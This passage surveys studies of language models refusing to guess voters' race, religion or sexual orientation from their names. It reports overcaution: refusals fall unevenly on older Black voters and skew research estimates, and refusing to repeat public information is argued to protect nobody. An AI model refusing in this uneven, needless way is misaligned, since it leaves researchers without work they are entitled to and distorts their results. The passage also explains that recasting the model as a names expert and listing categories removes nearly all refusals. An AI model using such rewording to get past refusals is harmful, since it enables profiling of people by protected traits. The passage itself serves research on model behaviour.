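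The best figures on refusals come from tests of race, and they vary widely between models. Pipal and colleagues asked three models for the race of nearly 18,000 voters in North Carolina. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable label for 50.5% of them, explicitly refused for about 21%, and answered "Unknown" for most of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 90.7%, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, labelled 95.6%.

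Refusals may protect people, but models refuse more often for some groups than for others. Haiku's missing labels were disproportionately those of older Black voters. Partly for this reason, a researcher who used only its labels would have overstated the true age gap of 4.3 years between white and Black voters by 6.0 years. In the profile study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request to describe a white man or a Black man but answered many of the requests about other groups.

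Rewording a request can remove most refusals. Dasanaike gave GPT-4o the names and counties of 2,000 Florida voters with several different prompts. With a minimal prompt, 1,842 answers were refusals or fell outside the expected categories. There were no such answers when the prompt described the model as an expert on names and listed the categories. With the same kind of prompt, 35 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, each gave one of the listed races for all but at most 27 of 2,000 voters in any state.

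Comparable refusal rates for religion and sexual orientation are hard to find. The models in the Lebanese test chose a religion when a prompt of this kind asked them to, so a model that refuses to answer a plainer question may still be able and willing to guess. A test of refusals should use both kinds of prompt and include people who have made their religion or orientation public, since refusing to repeat that information protects nobody.
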